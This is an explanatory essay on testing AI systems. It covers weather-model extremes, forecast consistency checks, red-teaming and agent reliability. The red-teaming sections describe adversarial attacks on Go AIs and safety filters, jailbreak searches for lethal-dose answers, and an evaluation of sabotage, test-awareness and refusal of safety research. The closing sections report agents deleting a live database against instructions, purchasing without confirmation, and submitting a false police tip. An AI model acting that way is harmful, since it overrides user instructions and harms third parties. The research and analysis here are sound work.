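FourCastNet is an early model, and the experiment covers one kind of extreme. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi) with HRES, a model from the European weather centre ECMWF that calculates the weather from physical equations for the atmosphere. The comparison covers every case in 2018 and 2020 in which heat, cold or wind at a place broke its 1979–2017 record for that month. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although one heatwave can produce many heat records.

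The AI models mostly beat HRES when all weather was counted, but HRES beat all of them on record-breaking events at nearly every forecast length. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as though their forecasts were capped near the old maximum. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) had earlier found a similar reversal in typhoon track forecasts, where Pangu-Weather was better overall but worse on the rare storms that turned suddenly.

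### Newer models reverse part of the gap

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, October 2026) argues that the comparison with HRES was unfair. Developers train models such as GraphCast to minimise squared error, which teaches them to output the average of the possible outcomes. If there is an even chance of 36°C and 42°C, the average is 39°C, so the forecast stays below a record of 40°C even if the model has learned the chances perfectly. HRES instead produces one possible course of the weather, which can include a record.

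Wessel and colleagues therefore compared *ensembles*, sets of 50 or more forecasts that together represent the range of possible outcomes. They tested two newer AI models, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. The table shows the improvement in Brier score for forecasts, made three days ahead, of whether a record would occur. It also shows the share of actual records that were hotter than every forecast in the ensemble, across forecasts made half a day to five days ahead.

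| | Improvement over the physics-based ensemble | Records hotter than every forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based ensemble | – | 39–45% |
| Physics-based ensemble with a statistical correction | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

This is a clear reversal for record heat, and it contradicts Zhang and colleagues' expectation that ensembles trained on the same historical data would have similar trouble. But the unfair comparison may not explain all of the earlier result. Zhang and colleagues also shifted each model's forecasts up and down to trade missed records against false alarms. That should partly make up for muted averages, yet HRES still did better than GraphCast.

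The size of the AI models' advantage also depends on which weather data their forecasts are checked against. Two standard reconstructions of the weather in 2022 contain 622,799 and 795,818 heat records, but only 317,268 appear in both. When checked against the reconstruction that Wessel and colleagues didn't use for their main results, the AI models and the physics-based ensemble were much closer, and the ensemble predicted records better for some forecast times. When checked against readings from 5,778 weather stations, the AI models were again better, by 7–10% three days ahead.

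Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast a cyclone's position better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. But FGN underestimated the strongest winds, and the physics-based ensemble came closer. A planner might therefore prefer the AI forecast for deciding which towns to evacuate, but should be more careful about using it to judge whether a sea wall will hold.

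These results are consistent with the FourCastNet experiment. A record temperature in London can be an ordinary one in Madrid, so a model's training data may include plenty of similar heat from elsewhere, just as FourCastNet could learn about Atlantic storms from Pacific ones. Neither of the October studies removed extremes from the training data, and Wessel and colleagues say their results don't rule out limits on extrapolation. The newer models' success with record heat is a good reason to trust them with record heat of that kind, but it is much weaker evidence of how they would handle a storm unlike any in the data.

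### How banks deal with the same problem

Banks have long used models that pass their routine tests but leave out the worst cases. A bank's one-day 99% *value at risk* is the loss it expects to exceed on only 1% of days. The bank checks the model with a *backtest*, which counts the days when the actual loss was larger. The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, introduced rules in 1996 under which the backtest covers 250 trading days. A correct model would produce an average of 2.5 days with losses above that level, and up to four raise no concern.

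The backtest is a fairly weak test of frequency. A bank whose losses exceed its value at risk on 2% of days, twice as often as they should, still has about a 44% chance of passing. The test also ignores the size of the losses. Suppose two banks report a value at risk of $10 million. On its bad days, one loses $11 million and the other $1 billion. If they have the same number of bad days, their backtest results are identical.

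*Expected shortfall* is the average loss on the worst days. Over the worst 1% of days, it would be $11 million for the first bank and $1 billion for the second. The Basel Committee later adopted expected shortfall over the worst 2.5% of days to set the capital that banks must hold against trading losses, though banks still backtest with value at risk. The worst 2.5% of a year's trading days is only about six days, and when losses are heavy-tailed, those days may well not include the disaster that dominates the average.

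In a *stress test*, the supervisor specifies a scenario, such as 10% unemployment and a one-third fall in house prices, and the bank estimates what it would lose. The supervisor chooses how severe the scenario is, so it doesn't have to appear in the data, and nobody has to say how likely it is. But the estimated loss is a conditional forecast, so if the scenario never happens, nobody finds out whether the estimate was right.

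### Checking answers without outcomes

Some errors in conditional forecasts are detectable without waiting for an outcome, because the forecasts contradict one another. Suppose the assistant gives a 10% chance that the agency will remove the limit, a 60% chance that admissions will rise if it does, and a 2% chance that both will happen. The last figure should be 6%. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned ten such rules into automatic tests, including this one:

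$$P(\text{condition}) \times P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{condition}) = P(\text{both})$$

A contradiction between forecasts can be measured by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against them. For example, if a forecaster gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning an election, a trader can sell it a bet on each party for 60 cents that pays a dollar if that party wins. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, because only one party can win, so the guaranteed profit is 20 cents.

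Forecasters with fewer contradictions tended to be more accurate. For some consistency rules, including those on conditional probabilities, the correlation was above 0.9. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) also found a positive correlation across models, though contradictions were common, often sizable, and worse where questions had many logical connections. These correlations compare forecasters' overall performance on questions with known outcomes, so they can't limit how wrong one model might be about one untried policy. The correlations between image tests have the same limitation.

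Making forecasts consistent doesn't necessarily make them accurate either. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to remove contradictions. Its answers became more consistent with the rules they had optimised for, but not with other rules, and its accuracy didn't improve. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training on real outcomes cut the guaranteed profit by 15% overall but made some contradictions worse, particularly between forecasts for an event and its opposite.

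Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) got better results in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* by training a small language model to read the reasoning behind related forecasts and reconcile them. They applied it and several alternatives to forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in contradictions among exclusive outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained reconciler | −9.3% | −86% |
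| Averaging ten forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |
| Moving to the nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without the training | +4.0% | −100% |

The last method removed every contradiction but made the forecasts less accurate. Most of the trained reconciler's gain depended on the written reasoning. Without it, the improvement in Brier score fell to 2.7%. The method handles only opposites, sets of mutually exclusive outcomes, and events that imply one another, so it doesn't yet cover conditional forecasts.

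A more basic weakness for planners is that consistency checks become less sensitive as the condition becomes less likely. If the assistant gives removing the limit a probability of zero, both sides of the rule above are zero, whatever probability it gives for a rise in admissions. Small probabilities have the same effect in practice. Suppose the assistant gives the condition a 0.1% chance and "both" no more than that. Because the trader has to profit even if the condition fails, Paleka and colleagues' formula then allows a gain of at most about 0.002, which is below their threshold of 0.01 for a failed check. The assistant could therefore put the chance of a rise in admissions if the limit is removed at 1% or 99% and pass either way.

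### Held-out extremes, physical laws and expert review

Hiding known extremes from a model, as Sun and colleagues did, is a stronger test because it compares the answers with real events. A developer could do the same by leaving the most severe recessions, outbreaks or policy changes out of the training data. If the model handled those well, that would be some evidence about a slightly worse case, provided the worse case works in the same way. But the test requires a lot of computing. Each of the 25 versions of FourCastNet took about a week to train on four processors, and repeating the full training of a large language model would take vastly more.

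Building physical laws into weather models, which researchers often suggest as a way to improve extrapolation, might not help with the strongest storms. Near a cyclone's centre, wind and pressure should balance in a known way. Sun and colleagues found that FourCastNet's forecasts broke this rule about equally whether or not the model had trained on strong storms, so breaking it doesn't explain why only some versions missed the Category 5 storms. Adding simulated extremes to the training data looks more promising, since the versions trained on strong storms did much better, but the added storms would only be as realistic as the simulator that produced them.

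Expert review can catch an answer that ignores something important. A pharmacist might notice that the assistant assumed people buy one packet at a time. Yuan and colleagues got a gain from written reasoning, which suggests that reviewers should see the argument as well as the number. But an expert's estimate for an untried policy has no track record either, so agreement between an expert and the assistant is reassuring only if they reached their answers fairly independently.

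### When a planner can use an unvalidated answer

An unvalidated answer is much safer to treat as a possibility to consider than as a probability to act on. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used an AI weather model to look for storms that have never happened. They started from Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, and searched for small changes to the initial weather that would send it towards the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. The resulting storm had a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's, which suggests a stronger storm. They found similar cases for four other hurricanes.

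The method doesn't estimate how likely such a storm is, but an emergency planner can ask whether the hospitals on its path have working generators without knowing that. If the storm is physically impossible, the planner has wasted some time, and a physics-based model or a meteorologist can often catch the mistake beforehand. A false probability can do more damage, because a planner who believes the storm is a one-in-a-million event may decide not to buy generators. A list of scenarios can also do more damage if the planner takes it to be complete. It is useful for an AI system to suggest twenty ways a policy could go wrong, but the list is very little evidence that there are no others.

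A planner can also use a doubtful number when the decision doesn't depend on its exact value. Suppose the health agency would remove the packet limit only if the chance of a rise in admissions were below 10%. If every plausible estimate lies between 30% and 90%, the agency should keep the limit. That range has to allow for the assistant being badly wrong, so asking it the same question several times isn't enough to set the range. If the plausible estimates fall on both sides of 10%, the agency could first remove the limit in a few randomly chosen districts, with a plan to restore it quickly. This would limit the harm from a mistake and give the agency its first outcomes for scoring the assistant's forecasts about B.

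## What does red-teaming add to an accuracy figure?

Planners ask about rare conditions to get a good answer, but other people look for rare queries to make the system fail. A developer can look for those queries first by *red-teaming*, which means deliberately searching for inputs on which a system fails.

A random test estimates how often failures occur in ordinary use. Red-teaming can show that a failure exists, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes some of it as a kind of "existence proof". Neither result can replace the other. If a tester spends a week finding one phrasing that gets the drug assistant to name a lethal dose, the developer still doesn't know how likely users are to type it by accident. And if a million random questions produce no such answer, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate for questions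 like those, but someone who searches for a failure may still find one.

### When someone chooses the query

A failure's rarity limits harm only when queries arrive by chance. The earlier formula for expected harm, $\sum_i f_i \,(1 - a_i)\, s_i$, weights each type of query by its share $f_i$. Let type $j$ be the phrasing that the tester found. Someone who wants the lethal dose sends only that phrasing, so for this person's queries $f_j$ is 1 and every other share is zero. The expected harm is then $(1 - a_j)\, s_j$, the chance of a failure times its severity, however rare the phrasing is in ordinary use.

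Suppose the phrasing turns up by chance once in ten million questions, the assistant fails on it every time, and each failure has a severity of 24, the weight used earlier for an overdose failure. At a million questions a month, these failures add an average of 2.4 units of harm to the 10,230 from the assistant's other errors. Then someone posts the phrasing online, and people use it 1,000 times in a month. Those answers do 24,000 units of harm, more than twice as much as all the other errors, while the headline accuracy falls by a tenth of a percentage point.

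Someone who keeps asking can get a dangerous answer even if the assistant rarely gives one. If one answer in 100 is dangerous, someone who asks 300 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one.

All this assumes that somebody wants to cause the failure. Nobody gains much by making the assistant call a white pill blue, so rarity is still good protection against that mistake.

In the board game Go, an AI's worst-case performance can be far below its average. KataGo is much stronger than any human player, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents that beat it in more than 97% of games. These opponents win by leading KataGo into serious blunders, even though they don't play Go well themselves. Human experts have learned to do the same without a computer's help.

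### Failures that random testing almost never meets

A rare failure can matter even without an adversary, and it may occur well within ordinary use. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, searched for such failures in two simulated tasks (*Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, 2018). In one, an AI drove a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. In the other, an AI controlled a humanoid body and failed if the body fell over.

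The team trained a second network to predict which starting conditions (the shape of the track, or the body's initial posture) would lead to a failure. The finished AI failed too rarely to supply many examples, so the second network learned from failures earlier in the AI's training. The team then drew a batch of starting conditions from the usual distribution, ran the AI from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the AI failed. The table gives the expected number of attempts before a failure, for the median of five trained AIs.

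| | Random testing | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

The humanoid AI had trained on fewer than 300,000 attempts. By the rule of three, random testing would need about 330,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of finding a failure. A developer could therefore run more attempts in testing than in training and still see no failures. The guided search found a failure in about six minutes, after 70 minutes of training the predictor, while random testing took 77 hours on average.

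Random testing was also a poor way to choose between systems. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid AI, saved at different points in training, and 36 had no failures in random testing. The version chosen using the guided method, with a correction for its biased sample, was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen using random testing.

The search depends on the finished AI failing in roughly the same ways as its earlier versions. A simpler search replayed the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. It found no failures in one of the humanoid AIs, because that AI had learned to handle those cases while still failing on others. A developer who retests only old failures can likewise miss the failures that remain.

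### Training a filter on the failures people find

Once a team has found failures, it can train the system on them. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt at this by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. A separate model, the filter, had to reject any new sentence that introduced an injury. Injuries stood in for a catastrophe that a future AI system must never cause.

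The team trained a first filter on ordinary story snippets and then added difficult examples in three rounds. Contractors wrote 1,492 snippets meant to fool the filter, a language model paraphrased such snippets into 12,514 more, and contractors using a software aid produced another 4,904. The team kept the total number of training examples the same, so any improvement came from the kind of example.

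| | First filter | Final filter |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in the ordinary test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Time for a contractor to find a failure unaided | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Time with the software aid | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Performance on the ordinary test did not drop, and finding a failure took about twice as long. But that test could hardly have shown an improvement, because there were only two misses to remove among its 100,033 snippets. Someone reading those snippets at random would meet a missed injury about once in 50,000, while a contractor trying to produce one could do so in under half an hour, even against the final filter.

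The remaining failures seemed milder. One researcher rated ten failures for each filter without knowing which filter each had gotten past. The worst for the first filter implied that a character had lost a hand, while the worst for the final filter implied only that a character's father was already dead. However, when the researchers used the software aid themselves, they produced more blatant failures than the contractors had, so how mild the failures seemed depended partly on who was searching.

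Ziegler told Filan (2022), in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, that the results were "a little bit disappointing" because the team had hoped for a much more reliable filter. He said they measured the ordinary failure rate because an AI that intended to cause harm might fail at random, so rarely that testing would probably miss it. They also measured how hard it was to find a failure through deliberate search, because such an AI might instead wait for some striking change in its inputs.

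### Does the search ever end?

Later work on Go suggests that patching known failures can leave a system open to very similar ones. KataGo's developer added positions based on Wang and colleagues' attack to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) retrained the original attacker against the patched version, and its win rate rose from 0% to 92%. They also put KataGo through nine rounds of alternating attack and defence. The final version lost only a few per cent of its games against attackers from earlier rounds, but a newly trained attacker beat it 81% of the time. The attacks generally worked less well when KataGo searched further ahead before each move.

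This is stronger evidence than it may seem, because Go ought to be an easy case. The rules are exact, the opponent has few legal moves, and KataGo is far better than the people who can spot its mistakes. But this evidence doesn't show that every system is equally fragile. Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute took several hours, instead of minutes, to find a general way round a newer model's safety rules, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They still found some weakness in every system they tested.

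More searching helps, but some failures may always remain. Suppose the first failure takes a minute to find, and each further failure takes twice as long as the one before. The tenth takes eight and a half hours and the twentieth takes a year. A team that spends 1,000 hours finds the first 15. If users then spend a million hours in total searching, they find ten more. Real failures won't follow this schedule so neatly, but a popular product's users can easily search for longer than its testers did.

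A failure with a specific trigger, like the odd string of characters discussed earlier, can be practically impossible to find by trying inputs. In an example Filan quotes from Ziegler and colleagues' paper, only about one input in $10^{24}$ causes the failure. At a trillion queries a day, such an input would turn up by chance about once every three billion years, so the realistic danger is someone who knows about the trigger and can construct such an input.

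Developers can address worst-case behaviour in three broad ways. They can search for failures and train on them, try to prove mathematically that no input causes a failure, or inspect the model's internals for behaviour that would appear only under other conditions. DeepMind (2019) similarly recommended adversarial testing, robust learning and formal verification. No search can guarantee that it has found every failure. Only proof could rule them all out, but it needs an exact definition of failure, and nobody has one for "dangerous medical advice". Inspection could reveal a failure without anyone having to guess the input that causes it, but it may miss one that people don't know how to recognise.

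### Objections to red-team results

Some of the failures that red-teamers report are not failures. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from a published test. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, would be borderline in seven, and would clearly be fine in two. A model that answers most of these requests may be correctly classifying them as harmless. Ziegler and colleagues found that their contractors tended to produce borderline cases, particularly against the stronger filters.

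Other failures are real but occur only on contrived inputs that nobody would send by accident. Whether they matter depends on whether anyone would send those inputs on purpose. If a strange phrasing elicits a lethal dose from the drug assistant, it probably needs fixing sooner than an equally strange one that makes the assistant misspell "ibuprofen". The objection that a failure is contrived has little force against Uesato and colleagues' results, because they searched only starting conditions that the AI could have met in ordinary use.

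Patching can also distort the test set. Suppose the drug assistant gets 99% of 10,000 random questions right, and its developer adds 500 questions that red-teamers found it gets wrong. Its score falls to 94.3%. If the developer then fixes those 500 answers and nothing else, the score rises to 99.05%, though accuracy on ordinary questions hasn't changed. It is better to score the two sets separately. In Ziegler and colleagues' data, 2.4% of the ordinary test snippets contained an injury, compared with 84% of those that contractors wrote with the software aid, so a combined score wouldn't represent either set.

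Red-teamers choose their prompts, so their success rate doesn't measure how often a model fails in deployment. Often it can't be compared with another red team's success rate either. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a published comparison in which one method succeeded on 89% of prompts and another on 31%. The first was scored on the most harmful-looking of 392 answers to each prompt, and the second on a single answer. With 392 tries, a prompt that works 1% of the time will produce at least one success 98% of the time.

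The judge that decides what counts as a success can also make equally harmful systems look different. In another of their examples, two systems both give harmful answers half the time, and the judge labels 80% of each system's answers correctly. But it wrongly flags more harmless answers from one system and misses more harmful answers from the other, so the measured rates of harmful answers are 60% and 46%.

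### What a red-team report should state

When a search finds nothing, the result means little unless readers know how hard the team looked. A report needs at least five pieces of information:

- What access the team had. Testers who can see a model's written reasoning may notice problems that its answers hide.
- How long they spent. Twenty minutes without a failure would have been unremarkable even for Ziegler and colleagues' first filter.
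- What they knew. A pharmacist and a software engineer will try different questions and recognise different errors.
- Why they stopped. A team that stops at its first failure and a team that finds one failure in 500 hours can both report "one failure found".
- What they found, how severe it was, and how many attempts it took.

Evaluators often disclose little about the access and resources they had. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, but only 0.35 for their access and resources, which include time, computing power and funding. Twelve of the reports gave some details of the evaluators' expertise. The scores measure how much the reports disclosed, not how good the testing was.

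A more recent report from the AI Security Institute, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), discloses much more about its search. The researchers tested whether four models, including GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, would sabotage safety research while working as assistants in a simulated AI company. They found no sabotage. They state that they could read the full reasoning of the Anthropic models but not of GPT-5, and that they built the scenarios by varying the purpose of the research, the task, whether the work might change or replace the model itself, and whether a user was present. An automatic grader flagged some transcripts as sabotage, but human reviewers checked a subset of these and judged every transcript they checked to be a false alarm.

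Another AI ran the scenarios and could rewind a conversation to try a different approach. Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish between whether a behaviour appeared on the last attempt, whether it appeared on any attempt, and the share of attempts in which it appeared, so that a result from one try is not confused with a result from 392. They also report that two of the models often refused to help with the safety research, which a count of sabotage alone would have left out.

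Souly and colleagues also checked how realistic the tests were. On ordinary coding tasks, the models could hardly distinguish simulated sessions from real ones. The sabotage scenarios were easier to recognise, and the early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it. The researchers acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident of escaping detection, or only after some trigger, and that they tried a limited set of scenarios. They therefore describe their results as initial evidence that this model doesn't tend to sabotage safety research.

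The drug assistant's developer could make a similarly limited claim. If three pharmacists and two software testers spent a planned 200 hours on the public version and never got it to name a lethal dose, the developer could report that result. It would be useful evidence that a casual user is unlikely to get a lethal dose from it in an afternoon, but much weaker evidence about a determined person with a month to spare. It would also give no estimate of how often the assistant misadvises a worried parent.

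## What changes when the system acts instead of answering?

Suppose a pharmacy chain lets the drug assistant, which has so far only answered questions, renew prescriptions too. It now opens patients' records, checks doses, orders tablets and writes to doctors. This makes it an *agent*, an AI system that uses tools to take a sequence of actions, each of which affects the situation it faces next. The assistant may be as accurate on any one step as it was on questions, but a long task gives it many chances to fail. One mistake can also put it in situations that its tests didn't contain, and its errors can do harm before anyone has read its output.

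### Many steps, many chances to fail

If each step succeeds with probability $p$ and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in $n$ steps is $1 - p^n$.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.3% |
| 99.9% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% |

At 99.9% accuracy per step, a 500-step task has about a 39% chance of containing an error. Reducing that chance to 1% would require an error rate of about one in 50,000 steps.

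Errors in real tasks are rarely independent, and this affects how many tasks contain an error. If each step has a 0.1% error rate, the chance of at least one error in 500 steps could be as low as 0.1%, if all the steps fail together, or as high as 50%, if no task ever contains two errors. Suppose the assistant makes mistakes only on patient records in an old format, which come up in 1% of renewals, and gets 10% of the steps wrong on those. Its average error rate is still 0.1% per step, but only about 1% of renewals contain an error, and those contain about 50 each. The assistant is then much more reliable than the table suggests for most patients, but useless for the few whose records are in the old format.

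Recovering from errors also helps. If the assistant notices and repairs 90% of its errors, and the rest are independent, the chance of an unrepaired error in 500 steps falls from 39% to 4.9%. But it can only repair what it can undo. It can correct a wrong dose in a draft order, but not after the patient has swallowed the drug.

A developer who tests whole tasks doesn't have to guess how errors correlate or how often the system recovers from them. By the rule of three, 300 complete renewals without an unrepaired error would support a failure rate below 1%, regardless of how errors cluster within a task. But 300 tasks of 500 steps each require running 150,000 steps, and someone has to check the results.

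Long tasks consist largely of easy steps, so rare slips on easy questions matter more for an agent than for a chatbot. On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, a test of such slips. It uses questions that people find easy, such as school arithmetic and simple logic, asks each one repeatedly, and gives credit for a question only if the model is right every time. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with just over 92%. When one correct answer was enough, the top twelve models all scored between 99.3% and 100%.

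The difference between those scores exaggerates the problem somewhat. A model's ordinary accuracy lies between them, and the stricter score falls as the number of attempts rises. A model that is right 99% of the time on a question has about a 10% chance of getting it wrong at least once in ten attempts. Still, the result shows that even the best current models sometimes fail questions they can answer.

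### How a mistake changes the next query

An agent's mistake can change the queries it faces next, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer to one person usually doesn't affect what the next person asks. The agent can therefore cause its own distribution shift. For example, if an agent opens the wrong patient's record, it may then have to explain why a healthy 20-year-old takes heart medication. Its tests may not include a case like this, because they always started from the right record.

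Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out how much this can cost in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. In *imitation learning*, a system learns to copy an expert's actions from examples. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, and each step costs between 0 (it goes well) and 1 (it goes as badly as possible). The learner chooses a different action from the expert in an average share $\varepsilon$ of the situations that the *expert* gets into. Then

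$$\text{learner's total cost} \;\le\; \text{expert's total cost} + T^2 \varepsilon$$

Until the learner makes a mistake, it meets only situations the expert would also have met, where its error rate is known. Its chance of ever leaving the expert's path is therefore at most $T\varepsilon$. After it leaves, its behavior is unknown, so each remaining step could incur the maximum loss of 1, for a total of at most $T$. Multiplying the two bounds gives $T^2\varepsilon$.

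With $T = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the chance of leaving the path is at most 10%, and the extra cost is at most $100^2 \times 0.001 = 10$, out of a possible 100. If each mistake affected only its own step, the extra cost would be at most 0.1. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises the bound from 10 to 40.

The bound of 10 describes the worst case, in which all the mistakes come at the start and the learner never recovers. A learner that errs 10% of the time on the first step and never again on the expert's path reaches this bound. If mistakes are equally likely at every step and the learner never recovers, the expected extra cost for 100 steps is about 4.9, because the average mistake comes about halfway through. Both learners have an average error rate of 0.001 over the expert's steps, so that average does not distinguish them, although the first does about twice as much damage. A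 learner that soon returns to the expert's path would do far better than either.

The obvious remedy is to train the system on the situations it gets itself into. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a way of doing this in 2011, called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"):

1. Train a first version on the expert's examples.
2. Let that version act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of them.
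4. Add the expert's answers to the training data, retrain, and repeat.

In a kart-racing game, a driver trained only on an expert's laps did not improve when given more of them, because they rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, in which the expert showed what to do in situations the driver had reached on its own, the driver no longer fell off the track. For the pharmacy, this would mean letting the assistant work on copies of patient records until it opened a wrong one, then having a pharmacist show it how to get back to the right one.

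With enough rounds, the extra cost is at most roughly $uT\varepsilon'$, where $\varepsilon'$ is the error rate on the situations the learner itself reaches, and $u$ is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If an expert can always limit that added cost to five steps' worth, and $\varepsilon'$ is also 0.001, the bound for 100 steps falls from 10 to 0.5. But if nobody can repair the mistake, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is no better than before. The learner's situations may also be harder than the expert's, which would make $\varepsilon'$ larger than $\varepsilon$.

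Developers train today's agents with *reinforcement learning* as well as imitation. The model acts in practice environments, and training rewards the actions that lead to success. This exposes the model to many of its own mistakes, so Ross and Bagnell's bound probably overstates the problem in situations like the ones it practiced. But the real internet contains situations that no practice environment includes. Before release, OpenAI has also replayed past sessions with simulated tools, but this covers only the kinds of work that people have already given an agent.

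### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents have become more dependable as they have become more accurate. The team ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline and can change bookings and issue refunds. The team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

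Each agent attempted every task five times. The team also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, changed the format of the data, and asked agents how confident they were in their results. From all this they calculated twelve metrics in four groups:

| Group | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency (4) | Whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, use the same actions in the same order, and cost about the same |
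| Robustness (3) | Whether success survives tool failures, format changes and rewording |
| Predictability (3) | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate and separates successes from failures |
| Safety (2) | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

The metric for consistent outcomes measures how reliably an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, which accuracy does not. If $\hat{p}$ is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, the task scores $(2\hat{p} - 1)^2$, and the metric is the average score over tasks. Suppose one agent always succeeds on eight tasks and always fails on two, while another succeeds on four of five attempts at each of the ten. Both are 80% accurate, but the first scores 1 for consistency and the second scores 0.36. A business could avoid giving the first agent the two tasks it fails, but the second might fail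 at any task. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the metric is useful only alongside accuracy.

Over the 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much more than overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents' confidence became better matched to their success rates, but on GAIA they got no better at distinguishing their successes from their failures. They handled broken tools well, yet many failed when the team merely reworded the instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

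How much weight to give "hardly at all" depends partly on whether one accepts the overall score. A third of its consistency component measures whether an agent spends similar amounts of time and money on each attempt, and another third measures whether it takes similar steps. A pharmacist who only wants the right tablets might not care about either. But outcome consistency was also low on its own, so the main finding doesn't depend on those choices. The results cover only two benchmarks, each with one way of connecting the models to tools, and stronger models have come out since.

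Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score. They calculate it as

$$\text{safety} = 1 - \Pr(\text{violation}) \times \text{average severity of a violation}$$

where severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that behaves safely on 99% of tasks and causes a catastrophe on the other 1% would score 0.99. If its three other group scores were 0.8, averaging in the safety score would give 0.8475, compared with 0.85 for an agent that never broke a rule. The catastrophes would cost it a quarter of a percentage point. Rabanser and colleagues therefore recommend treating safety as a hard constraint, so that no amount of consistency can make up for a decline.

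Reporting safety separately is clearly better than averaging it in, but a score of 0.99 still looks reassuring, and the most serious violation counts only four times as much as the mildest. The newest models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, and serious violations were rare. But running 26 tasks five times gives only 130 attempts. Even if those attempts were independent and none contained a serious violation, the true rate of serious violations could be as high as 2.3%.

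### When the output is an action

A chatbot that recommends deleting the wrong file makes the same mistake as an agent that deletes it, but the chatbot's user has a chance to notice before acting. In the formula for expected harm, $s_i$ can therefore rise while $f_i$ and $a_i$ stay the same. Rabanser and colleagues mention a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

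An agent can also harm people who have never used it. This weakens the no-requirement reading, which holds only if nobody relies on the system for unusual requests. Two incidents from the summer of 2026 involved organisations that had no dealings with the agents.

#### A false tip about a murder

The first happened during one of Anthropic's own automated tests. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was assigned to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it landed on a page about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia, with a police tip form. The page contained no description of a suspect, but the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named there. It left the contact fields empty and submitted the form.

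The model's instructions banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Their writer had evidently considered several ways to do damage on a random web page, but did not list false witness statements. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that, according to police records, the website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. Neither article mentions an earlier test of what the model would do with a police form.

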